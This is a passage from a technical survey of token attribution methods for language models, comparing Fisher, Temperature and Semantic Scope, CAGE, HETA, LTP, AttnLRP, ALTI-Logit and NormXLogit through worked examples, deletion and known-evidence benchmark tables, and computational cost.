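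Fisher Scope can also rank "dogs" first. In the earlier variation on the small model, "dogs" affected only the second entry of *h* and "often" only the first. If *h* were still (7, 2), Fisher Scope would give "dogs" a score of 1 and "often" about 0.002, while Temperature Scope would give them 0.27 and 0.96.

### A hidden contrast

If only two words, a and b, have any real probability, the Fisher matrix simplifies to

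F = p(a) p(b) (u_a − u_b)(u_a − u_b)ᵀ

Its main direction is then the difference between the two output vectors, the same direction that a contrastive explanation uses. For "bark" and "barks", the variance is 0.982 × 0.018 × 2², or 0.071. So in such a case Fisher Scope, although class-blind, ranks the tokens exactly as a contrastive gradient norm would with the model's two leading candidates as target and foil.

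When many words are plausible, a single direction can't represent all the contrasts between them. In LLaMA-3.2 1B, the first direction accounted for about 37% of the total variance in F on average, and the first ten accounted for about 65%. Yet using up to 256 directions improved deletion test results only marginally, and each added direction requires another backward pass.

### Confidence and entropy

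A word's logit equals the length of *h* times the dot product of the word's output vector with the direction of *h*. Making *h* longer without changing its direction therefore multiplies all the logits by the same factor, which widens the gaps between them and makes the model more confident. Lowering a chatbot's temperature setting has the same effect. In the small model, halving *h* to (3.5, 1) would reduce the probability of "bark" from 0.98 to 0.87. Temperature Scope measures how much each token could change the length of *h*.

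Liu and colleagues treat this as equivalent to explaining entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. That holds only while the direction of *h* stays the same. The entropy of the small model's output is 0.091 (using natural logarithms). Adding 1 to the first entry of *h* hardly changes it, but adding 1 to the second lowers it to 0.018. The gradient of the entropy therefore points almost entirely along the second entry, while Temperature Scope mainly measures change along the first. In a real model, the two explanations could highlight different tokens.

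Liu and colleagues recommend Temperature Scope for sequences of numbers. They gave a LLaMA model values from the Lorenz system, a chaotic model of the atmosphere, and its prediction for the next value was a bell curve over about 20 numbers. Semantic Scope, applied to the true next value, explained only one of these numbers. Temperature Scope highlighted earlier stretches of the series that resembled its end. It did the same for a random walk, where a sudden early drop resembled one near the end only by chance.

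Fisher Scope gave the early numbers of the Lorenz series much lower scores. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because the method also covers words that aren't numbers. But the Fisher matrix weights each word by its probability, so words with almost no probability should count for little, and the reason for the low scores remains unclear.

### Deletion tests on six models

Liu and colleagues tested the Scopes on two kinds of text, with 1,000 passages of each. The first, LAMBADA, contains stories whose last word is hard to guess without the wider context. The second contains German sentences from TED talks with English translations, and the model has to predict the last English word. For each method, they replaced the highest-ranked 5, 10 and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and combined the resulting drops in the correct word's log-probability into one score.

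They then compared the best Scope with the better of two established methods, gradient × input and integrated gradients. A positive number in the table means the Scope did better.

| Model | LAMBADA | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | 0.036 | 0.049 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 0.055 | 0.029 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.141 | 0.025 (not significant) |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.162 | 0.081 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 0.109 | 0.037 |
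| Gemma-3 4B | 0.110 | −0.145 |

The Scopes significantly outperformed the established methods in 10 of the 12 settings, but several margins are small. The established methods scored between 0.77 and 1.72, and the significant improvements over them were about 3% to 12%. The procedure also slightly favours the Scopes, because it compares the best of three Scopes with the best of only two established methods, and selects both on the same passages it uses for the comparison.

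Integrated gradients performed clearly best on translation with Gemma-3 4B. Liu and colleagues suspect this is due to the model's architecture, since most of its attention layers cover only nearby tokens. The way tokens were deleted may also matter, because the test replaced them with the zero vector, which integrated gradients also used as its baseline. When the researchers used a padding token instead, Temperature Scope scored 0.48 in this setting and the best established method scored 0.43. A Scope then came first or tied for first in all 12 settings, although the methods hardly differed on Gemma-3 1B.

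### Why would a class-blind score predict one word's fall?

The best-scoring Scope was always Fisher or Temperature. This is surprising because the test measures the probability of one particular word, and neither of them uses that word. The comparison between Fisher Scope and Semantic Scope is the cleanest, because they share a formula and differ only in direction. Fisher Scope had the higher average in all 12 settings, by 0.01 to 0.14.

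Liu and colleagues explain this by saying that the tokens that change the whole distribution are also the ones its likely words depend on most. That is plausible when the correct word is among the likely ones, since disturbing the prediction will probably lower that word's probability.

Another possible explanation is that the class-specific methods explained the wrong quantity. The test measures a log-probability, but those methods started from a raw logit, which includes any component common to all the words' logits. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, computed integrated gradients for the logit and the log-probability of the same generated token, using the model OLMoE and 120 questions. The two rankings of the prompt tokens had an average correlation of only 0.57.

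In the small model, the gradient of the log-probability of "bark" with respect to *h* is about (0.0001, 0.036), which has nearly the same direction as Fisher Scope's (0, 1). The gradient of the logit is (0.5, 1). Fisher Scope may therefore have done better because it removes the shared part, which a class-specific map of the log-probability would also remove. Liu and colleagues didn't include such a map, so their results don't show that choosing a particular word to explain is useless.

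They also scored gradient × input and integrated gradients by length, which put these methods at the same disadvantage as in the 2022 tests of ALTI. This can't explain why Fisher Scope beat Semantic Scope, since neither gives signed scores. But signed versions of the established methods might have done better.

The test covers only one word per passage. Fisher Scope would give "liberal" and "conservative" the same map, and Liu and colleagues recommend Semantic Scope for studying bias.

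### Was this the first method of its kind?

Liu and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, Fisher and Temperature Scopes are the first gradient-based methods to attribute the full distribution. Their reason is that earlier methods explain a single number, but a single number can depend on every word's probability, as entropy and KL divergence do.

Researchers had already taken gradients of both entropy and KL divergence. *Inseq* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023) presents a software toolkit that lets users choose the entropy of the output as the number to explain. The toolkit's current documentation, *Step Functions*, also lists KL divergence as a ready-made option. For text classifiers, *CUE* (2023) traces changes in the model's uncertainty back to input tokens.

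KL divergence can have a useful gradient when it compares predictions for two different inputs, because it is then no longer at its minimum. Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation*, compared a translation model's predictions with and without the preceding sentences. They used the gradient norm of the KL divergence between the two distributions to find which earlier words had caused the difference. In one case, the model translated "they" as the feminine "elles", although the word referred to a king and a woman, which requires the masculine "ils" in French. The method picked out "mob of market women" in the previous sentence.

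The claim to be first is therefore too broad, though it may be true that none of these earlier methods uses the Fisher matrix to measure how sensitive the distribution is around a single, unchanged input.

A later method mixes several explained quantities. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, give token i the score

M_i × (β S_i + γ K_i)

M_i is token i's share under a form of attention rollout that also accounts for the lengths of the value vectors, and it is the same whichever output word is being explained. S_i measures the curvature of one output word's log-probability, so it depends on the word chosen. Pramanik and colleagues include it to deal with saturation. K_i is the KL divergence between the output distributions with and without token i. The user sets the weights β and γ.

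Pramanik and colleagues tested HETA on texts that combine an irrelevant story with a science passage containing the answer to a question. Their score is the attribution on the passage minus the attribution on the story. HETA scored between 4.25 and 5.10 on four models, and the next best method scored between 3.35 and 3.78. These numbers are hard to interpret because Pramanik and colleagues say they scale the attributions to add up to 1. HETA's attributions are non-negative, so after this scaling the difference couldn't exceed 1.

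### Answers that are many words long

A chatbot's answer consists of many predictions, each with its own distribution. One way to explain the whole answer is to treat the model as a black box. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) changes parts of the input and measures how much the output changes.

Another way is to add up the maps of the individual words, since the log-probability of an answer is the sum of its words' log-probabilities, each given the prompt and the words before it. But each map also gives scores to words the model has already written. In Nguyen's experiment, the question received 25% of the total attribution and the earlier words of the answer received 29%. Someone who wants to know which part of the prompt led to the answer could wrongly conclude that the prompt mattered little, which Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy.

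Dropping the scores of the generated words loses information too, because the prompt may have influenced the answer through those words. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) describes CAGE, a method that traces this indirect influence. CAGE starts with an attribution map for each generated word, which any attribution method can produce. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales each map to add up to one. It then combines the maps into a graph in which each generated word has links from the words before it.

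Suppose that a model continues "dogs often" with "bark loudly", and the rescaled maps are:

| Generated word | "dogs" | "often" | "bark" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "bark" | 0.6 | 0.4 | – |
| "loudly" | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

If one drops the score of "bark", the prompt words keep only 0.1 and 0.2 for "loudly". CAGE passes the 0.7 back through "bark" instead:

"dogs": 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.52

"often": 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.48

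For a longer answer, let A be the matrix of all the direct links. The total influence is

Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where A² covers routes with two steps, A³ those with three, and so on. The sum ends after finitely many terms because links run only from earlier words to later ones. To explain several words of the answer together, CAGE adds up their rows of Y.

CAGE is attribution rollout across generated words instead of layers, and it has the same weakness as ALTI's shares. "Loudly" may depend only on the fact that "bark" is a verb, which came from "often". CAGE would still give "dogs" 60% of what passes through "bark", because "dogs" had a 60% share in the choice of the whole word. Like gradient-weighted rollout, CAGE loses evidence against a word, because Walker and Ewetz set negative scores to zero to keep the totals stable as they passed through the graph.

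CAGE was tested on two Llama 3 and two Qwen 3 models, using whole sentences instead of tokens. For math word problems with irrelevant sentences added, the measure was how many relevant sentences received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the attribution. CAGE did better than adding up the direct maps in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average improvement of 40%. The gains were large for methods that delete or replace sentences, but often small for integrated gradients. The measure also rewards an even spread, which CAGE may produce just by averaging over many routes.

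Deletion tests don't have this problem, and CAGE scored best on all of them. It reduced the area under the answer's probability curve, where lower is better, by 16% on average for the mathematical problems and by 11% for two other tasks.

The same experiments provide further evidence on class-blind scores. Plain perturbation and context length probing delete the same sentences, but plain perturbation measures the fall in the log-probability of the generated words, while context length probing measures the KL divergence over the whole vocabulary. Without CAGE, context length probing did better on the basic deletion measure in all eight combinations of model and task in the main results. The problem with raw logits can't explain this, because plain perturbation already uses log-probabilities, and the result supports Liu and colleagues' explanation. With CAGE, however, plain perturbation did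 better in six of the eight.

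## How the methods compare in tests and in cost

Deletion tests measure one word's probability, while known-evidence tests on language models mostly concern the choice between two words. So each kind of test favours maps of the quantity it measures.

Neither test directly checks whether a map explains the whole distribution. Suppose a model gives "bark" and "barks" a probability of 0.5 each, and deleting a token moves all of the probability of "barks" to "blue". A deletion test for "bark" would show no effect, although the distribution has changed a great deal. Only one of the comparisons below measures changes in the whole distribution, and the gradient methods in it explain a single word's logit.

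### 29,000 sentences and six models

Arras and colleagues compared five class-specific methods on about 29,000 sentences from Wikipedia. In each sentence, at least one noun that differs in number from the subject stands between the subject and its verb, as in "The dogs near the tree bark", so a method that favours the nearest noun will do badly. They tested the methods on two sizes each of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2. GPT-2 and Llama received only the text before the verb, about 11 tokens on average, while BERT also received the text after it, about 30 tokens in total.

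All the maps explained the difference between the logits of the two verb forms. Each model gave the correct form the higher logit in 92% to 97% of the sentences, and only those sentences counted. The table shows the mean reciprocal rank of the subject.

| Method | BERT base | BERT large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2 1B | Llama-3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 0.808 | 0.852 | 0.623 | 0.557 |
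| LRP | 0.637 | 0.521 | 0.706 | 0.754 | 0.533 | 0.622 |
| AttnLRP | 0.705 | 0.580 | 0.634 | 0.658 | 0.814 | 0.764 |
| Gradient norm | 0.718 | 0.551 | 0.551 | 0.546 | 0.366 | 0.311 |
| Gradient × input | 0.316 | 0.249 | 0.353 | 0.408 | 0.407 | 0.413 |
| Random scores | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.326 | 0.326 |

Gradient × input did no better than random scores on the small GPT-2. LRP and AttnLRP do the same calculation with a modified backward pass, which treats a few quantities as constants or splits products in half. These changes make the maps fairly good, with scores of 0.706 for LRP and 0.634 for AttnLRP.

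One of the benchmark's three other measures is how often the subject is among the two highest-ranked tokens. AttnLRP achieved this for 88% of the sentences on both Llama models, and ALTI-Logit for 87% on the small GPT-2. Another measure is the share of all positive scores that falls on the subject. LRP slightly beat ALTI-Logit here on GPT-2, but no method scored above 0.41 on any model, so even the best maps gave most of their positive scores to other words.

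The last measure counts a token as correct if it belongs to the subject and has a positive score, or lies outside the subject and has a score of zero or less. Gradient × input did best, at about the level of random scores (0.50 to 0.61), and every other method did worse than random. Arras and colleagues conclude that the measure is based on a false assumption, because words outside the subject can also legitimately support the correct verb. In addition, about 85% of the tokens in the GPT-2 sentences lie outside the subject, so a map with a negative score for every token would get about 0.85, higher than any method tested.

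### The labelling error

The 2023 test of ALTI-Logit counted the first subject in each sentence as the evidence. In "When the man arrives, the dogs near the tree bark", that would be "man", although the subject of "bark" is "dogs". Arras and colleagues instead used a program that analyses sentence structure to find the subject of the relevant verb, and discarded unclear cases.

The new labels raised ALTI-Logit's score on the small GPT-2 from about 0.60 to 0.81, an increase twice as large as the gap between ALTI-Logit and LRP on that model. A method's absolute score in a known-evidence test can thus depend more on the labels than on the method. The new labels may also contain errors, because the program isn't perfect.

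### Why does the best method depend on the model?

ALTI-Logit came first on GPT-2 and AttnLRP on Llama. On BERT, the gradient norm and AttnLRP were close, though the gradient norm had a small advantage because the researchers tried two versions and reported the better one. Arras and colleagues say they can't yet explain these differences, since most components of the models are similar.

In their example maps for Llama, ALTI-Logit gave high scores to the subject but also to the special token that marks the start of the text, while AttnLRP gave them mainly to the subject. Achtibat and colleagues had seen high scores concentrate on the same kind of token in Llama-2 when they held the attention weights constant, as both ALTI-Logit and LRP do. BERT's inputs also contain special tokens and GPT-2's normally don't, which might be why LRP beat AttnLRP only on GPT-2. Leaving special tokens out of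 the ranking could test this idea. But it wouldn't explain why the gradient norm works well on BERT and hardly at all on Llama.

The benchmark includes no class-blind method, so it doesn't show how much a map improves when it is computed for a specific output word. It also covers only one kind of grammar.

### Deletion tests on larger models

In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) ran deletion tests on models with up to 32 billion parameters. Their method, LTP, passes the output vector of the word to be explained backward through a linearised version of the model. This gives a vector for each input position, and a token's score is the dot product of its embedding with the vector at its position.

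The comparison used three tasks: completing facts, answering questions about a passage, and judging film reviews. One test replaced the highest-ranked tokens with zero vectors, and the other kept only those tokens. Both tracked the probability of the correct next token. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the table shows the area under the second test's probability curve minus the area under the first's, so higher is better.

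| Method | Facts | Passage questions | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTP | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |
| Attention weights, last layer | 19.6 | 60.1 | 11.9 |
| Attention weights, mean | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| DePass | 16.3 | 59.2 | −15.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Plain gradient | 10.8 | −3.3 | 0.1 |
| Gradient × input | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Attention rollout | 2.5 | 28.9 | 7.1 |
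| Random scores | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

LTP came first on all three tasks, but not on every model. On film reviews with Llama-2-7B, mean attention scored 31.9 and LTP 26.3. On facts with Qwen3-4B, DePass scored 20.5 and LTP 15.8.

Raw attention weights did surprisingly well, given that they are class-blind and many researchers distrust them. For questions about a passage, mean attention almost matched LTP. The answer to such a question is a word or two in the passage, so a map may only need to show which part of the passage the model attended to. As with ALTI's results in 2022, a method can score high in a deletion test without distinguishing between output words.

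The comparison leaves out ALTI-Logit and AttnLRP, the two methods that did best on GPT-2 and Llama in the verb benchmark. The absence of AttnLRP matters more, because LTP is nearly the same method. By default, LTP assigns half of an attention head's effect to the value vectors and a quarter each to the queries and keys. AttnLRP's rule of splitting every product in half gives the same proportions, and LTP takes its treatment of the softmax from AttnLRP. The results are therefore better evidence for this family of methods than for LTP as a new method.

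The tests also suggest that explanations score worse when they hold attention weights constant. When Jantsch and colleagues assigned the whole effect to the value vectors, which amounts to holding the attention weights constant, the score for film reviews fell from 38.3 to 28.4 in a separate run. AttnLRP's advantage over LRP on Llama in the verb benchmark suggests the same.

### A test that random scores can win

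Grad-ELLM, the method of Huang and Chan, combines gradients with attention. For each token, it multiplies the value vector by the gradient of the predicted word's logit with respect to the attention block's output, and weights the result by how well the token's key matches the current query. The weights are the raw matches rescaled to run from 0 to 1, which spread the scores over more tokens than softmax weights would. Grad-ELLM then sets negative scores to zero and sums the scores across layers.

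Huang and Chan also changed the deletion test. They treat each token's score as a probability and keep or remove the token at random, instead of removing a fixed number of top tokens. They measure how far the whole output distribution moves using the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities word by word. An earlier version of this test was unfair to methods with low average scores. On film reviews, it kept about 80 tokens with random scores but only about 20 with most gradient methods. Huang and Chan therefore raise the scores to a power that makes the expected number of tokens kept the same for every method.

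The table shows averages over five datasets. Higher is better in every column.

| Method | Llama, keeping tokens | Llama, removing tokens | Mistral, keeping tokens | Mistral, removing tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 0.401 | 1.115 | 0.383 | 0.491 |
| Random scores | 0.379 | 1.078 | 0.333 | 0.548 |
| Best of seven established methods | 0.339 | 0.974 | 0.348 | 0.405 |

Random scores beat all seven established methods in three of the four columns, and beat Grad-ELLM in one. Huang and Chan suggest that Mistral depends less on a few key tokens because of its attention design, so random removal disrupts it more. But random scores came second on Llama too, so this can't be the whole explanation. The test rewards scores that work well as probabilities, even if they don't put the tokens in the right order. Huang and Chan acknowledge this, and add that Grad-ELLM's evenly spread maps may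 do worse when only the order counts.

How well attention weights from the last layer rank depends heavily on the test. They came second on facts and on film reviews in Jantsch and colleagues' tests, but last or second to last on Llama in this test.

### Ranking components instead of tokens

Arora and colleagues compared methods by how well they rank a model's internal components. Their own method, Matryoshka attribution, learns its ranking through training. Each training step picks a random number k, mostly preserves the k highest-ranked components, and largely replaces the others with their values from a different prompt. It then adjusts the ranking to preserve the model's preference for the original answer over the other prompt's answer. Like a contrastive map, the ranking therefore explains the gap between two logits, but for a whole task rather than a single prediction.

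The method leads the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark with a score of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The score is the average logit gap when only the top components keep their values, relative to the gap in the full model. A score of 5.6 means the gap became several times larger than in the full model, which can happen when a method leaves out components that oppose the answer. Arora and colleagues point out that the score favors large gaps over small, sufficient sets of components. Integrated gradients did about as well on a second measure, which counts only whether the original answer still wins and gives more weight to small sets.

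The rankings differed most on feed-forward blocks. The weaker gradient methods differed from Matryoshka attribution on these blocks but not on attention heads. AttnLRP's ranking was fairly close to Matryoshka attribution's throughout. The differences on feed-forward blocks are a reason to be cautious about methods like ALTI-Logit, which don't trace the output of those blocks back to tokens.

Jantsch and colleagues compared LTP's scores for 1,024 attention heads with the effect of replacing each head's output. The correlation was 0.80, but the rank correlation was only 0.39 because about 900 of the heads had almost no effect and their order was mostly noise.

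### Are contribution methods tied to one architecture?

In *NormXLogit*, Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar (2025) object that methods that trace vectors through the layers fit only certain architectures, a problem when new models appear so often, and that almost all of these methods ignore the output layer. Pilehvar had helped develop two such methods, GlobEnc and DecompX.

Their alternative, NormXLogit, ignores the layers between the input embeddings and the final vectors. It applies the output layer to the final vector at each token's position and takes the logit of the word or label to be explained. It then multiplies this logit by the length of the token's input embedding, because rare and informative words tend to have longer embeddings. The resulting score is class-specific and signed. But the method doesn't measure whether the position used for the prediction received any information from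 that token, so the score isn't a contribution in the sense used here.

These are average drops in the predicted label's probability when the top tokens are masked or deleted:

| Method | BERT, film reviews | BERT, sentence inference | BERT, question answering | Llama 2, film reviews | Llama 2, sentence inference | Llama 2, question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DecompX | 0.574 | 0.585 | 0.460 | – | – | – |
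| NormXLogit | 0.423 | 0.556 | 0.402 | 0.341 | 0.519 | 0.363 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.367 | 0.466 | 0.364 | 0.220 | 0.448 | 0.336 |
| Gradient × input | 0.339 | 0.456 | 0.364 | 0.236 | 0.442 | 0.353 |
| Random scores | 0.245 | 0.361 | 0.273 | 0.256 | 0.421 | 0.284 |

DecompX could run only on BERT, where it did best. NormXLogit came second on BERT and first on Llama 2. On film reviews with Llama 2, both gradient methods did worse than random scores. Abbasi and colleagues again put the gradient methods at a disadvantage by discarding the signs of their scores. NormXLogit did much worse when the test kept only the top tokens. On sentence inference with BERT, the label's probability then fell by 0.38 with NormXLogit, 0.36 with random scores and 0.16 with DecompX.

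The objection about architecture is fair for the available code. DecompX supports BERT-like models, and Arras and colleagues decided against adapting ALTI-Logit to BERT because that would have needed a substantial redesign. Adapting such methods takes work, but nothing in principle prevents it. DePass also follows token vectors forward, and Jantsch and colleagues ran it on Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. The other objection doesn't apply to ALTI-Logit, DecompX or DePass, because all three use the output layer.

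Abbasi and colleagues also compared maps from a RoBERTa model with grammatical evidence. In the upper layers, maps that left out the embedding lengths matched the evidence better for the correct word than for the incorrect one. Maps for the word "plural" matched it better than both, although "plural" was not one of the candidates. All the test sentences depended on grammatical number, so the vector for "plural" may point more directly at the relevant information than the vector for any particular verb or pronoun.

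### One map or many

A mixing map needs no backward pass. In a model that generates text from left to right, one forward pass over a finished text gives the maps for every prediction, because each position has its own row in the matrix. A gradient method would need a separate backward pass for each prediction.

Gradients and relevance propagation also need a separate pass for each candidate word. If the scores are signed, comparing two words takes no further passes, because the map for the difference between their logits is the difference between their maps. This doesn't hold for gradient norms.

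Computing gradient × input or LRP scores for the whole vocabulary of Llama-3.2-1B takes only 2,048 backward passes, rather than one for each of its 128,256 items. All the logits are dot products with the same hidden state, which has 2,048 entries, so one pass per entry is enough.

Forward decomposition produces the same kind of result by working from the input to the output. Once DecompX or DePass has computed each token's part of the final hidden state, a single multiplication by the output matrix gives every token's score for every vocabulary item. For a ten-token prompt, this multiplication takes about as much computation as calculating the model's logits at ten positions. Most of the computation is spent carrying the vectors through the layers, and it grows with the number of tokens.

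Jantsch and colleagues compared running times on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For short factual prompts, LTP took 5 seconds and DePass took 15. For questions about passages, LTP took 129 seconds and DePass took 5,452. If LTP needed another full run for each additional word, the two methods would take the same time at about three words per prediction on the short prompts and 42 on the passages. The actual numbers are higher because a backward method can reuse its forward run.

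### Memory and code

Forward decomposition needs a lot of memory because it keeps a vector for every pair of positions. For 512 tokens in the base version of BERT, that is 512 × 512 vectors with 768 entries each, or about 0.8 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. An ordinary run has only 512 such vectors at each layer, which take 1.6 megabytes. ALTI can reduce each vector to a single number as soon as it measures that vector's distance to the block's output.

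Abbasi and colleagues measured how many 512-token texts BERT could process at once with 48 gigabytes of memory, and the average time per text.

| Method | Texts at once | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|
| NormXLogit | 750 | 0.0005 |
| Gradient norm | 100 | 0.008 |
| Gradient × input | 100 | 0.008 |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 2 | 1.4 |
| DecompX | 1 | 2.4 |

DecompX is sometimes slow, but on single texts of 40 tokens it took half as long as the gradient methods. Backward methods need extra memory to store values from the forward run, but LTP's peak memory use on the passages was only about 2% higher than DePass's.

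Ordinary gradients work on any model without new code, while LRP and AttnLRP need changes to the non-linear parts of each architecture. Arras and colleagues wrote AttnLRP as a modified gradient, which avoids replacing the backward calculation of every layer. Their version was also 1.8 to 2 times as fast as the original software on BERT and about 1.6 times as fast on Llama-3.2-1B. Matryoshka attribution must be trained for each task, but this can take little compute. Ranking whole components took 500 backward passes, while integrated gradients with ten steps took between 1,000 and 10,000.

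All these methods need access to the model's internals, so they can't explain a chatbot that is available only through a website.

The table summarises the main methods. "Output number" means any number computed from the logits, such as a logit, a logit difference or the entropy.

| Method | Explained quantity | Signed | Scores add up to | Main assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | Hidden state | No | 1 | Attention weights measure contributions; residual counts for half | One forward run |
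| ALTI | Hidden state | No | 1 | Constant attention weights; one number per vector; no feed-forward blocks | One forward run plus a split of each attention block |
| Gradient norm | Any output number | No | No fixed total | Inputs change only slightly | One backward pass per quantity |
| Gradient × input | Any output number | Yes | Usually not the quantity | Model is roughly linear | One backward pass per quantity |
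| Integrated gradients | Any output number | Yes | Change from the baseline | Choice of baseline and path | Often 20 to 300 backward passes per quantity |
| Fisher Scope | Whole distribution | No | No fixed total | Inputs change only slightly; one direction is enough | One backward pass, plus finding the direction |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | One logit | No | No fixed total | Evidence against the word doesn't count | One backward pass per word |
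| LRP | Logit or logit difference | Yes | The quantity, apart from biases | Constant attention weights, standard deviations and activation slopes | One backward pass per quantity |
| AttnLRP | Logit or logit difference | Yes | Not the quantity, because the softmax absorbs a part | Equal split of products; constant standard deviations and slopes | One backward pass per quantity |
| ALTI-Logit | Logit or logit difference | Yes | The quantity without the feed-forward terms | ALTI's shares; constant attention weights | About two forward runs |
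| DecompX | Logit or logit difference | Yes | The quantity | As for LRP, plus a rule for dividing biases | One expensive forward run, then one matrix product for all words |
| NormXLogit | One logit | Yes | No fixed total | A token's own final vector reflects its influence | One forward run |

The part that the softmax absorbs in AttnLRP can be large. In LTP, which treats the softmax the same way, this part was only about 2.3% per layer, but over the whole model the token scores differed from the logit by an average of 73% of its size, compared with 101% for gradient × input.
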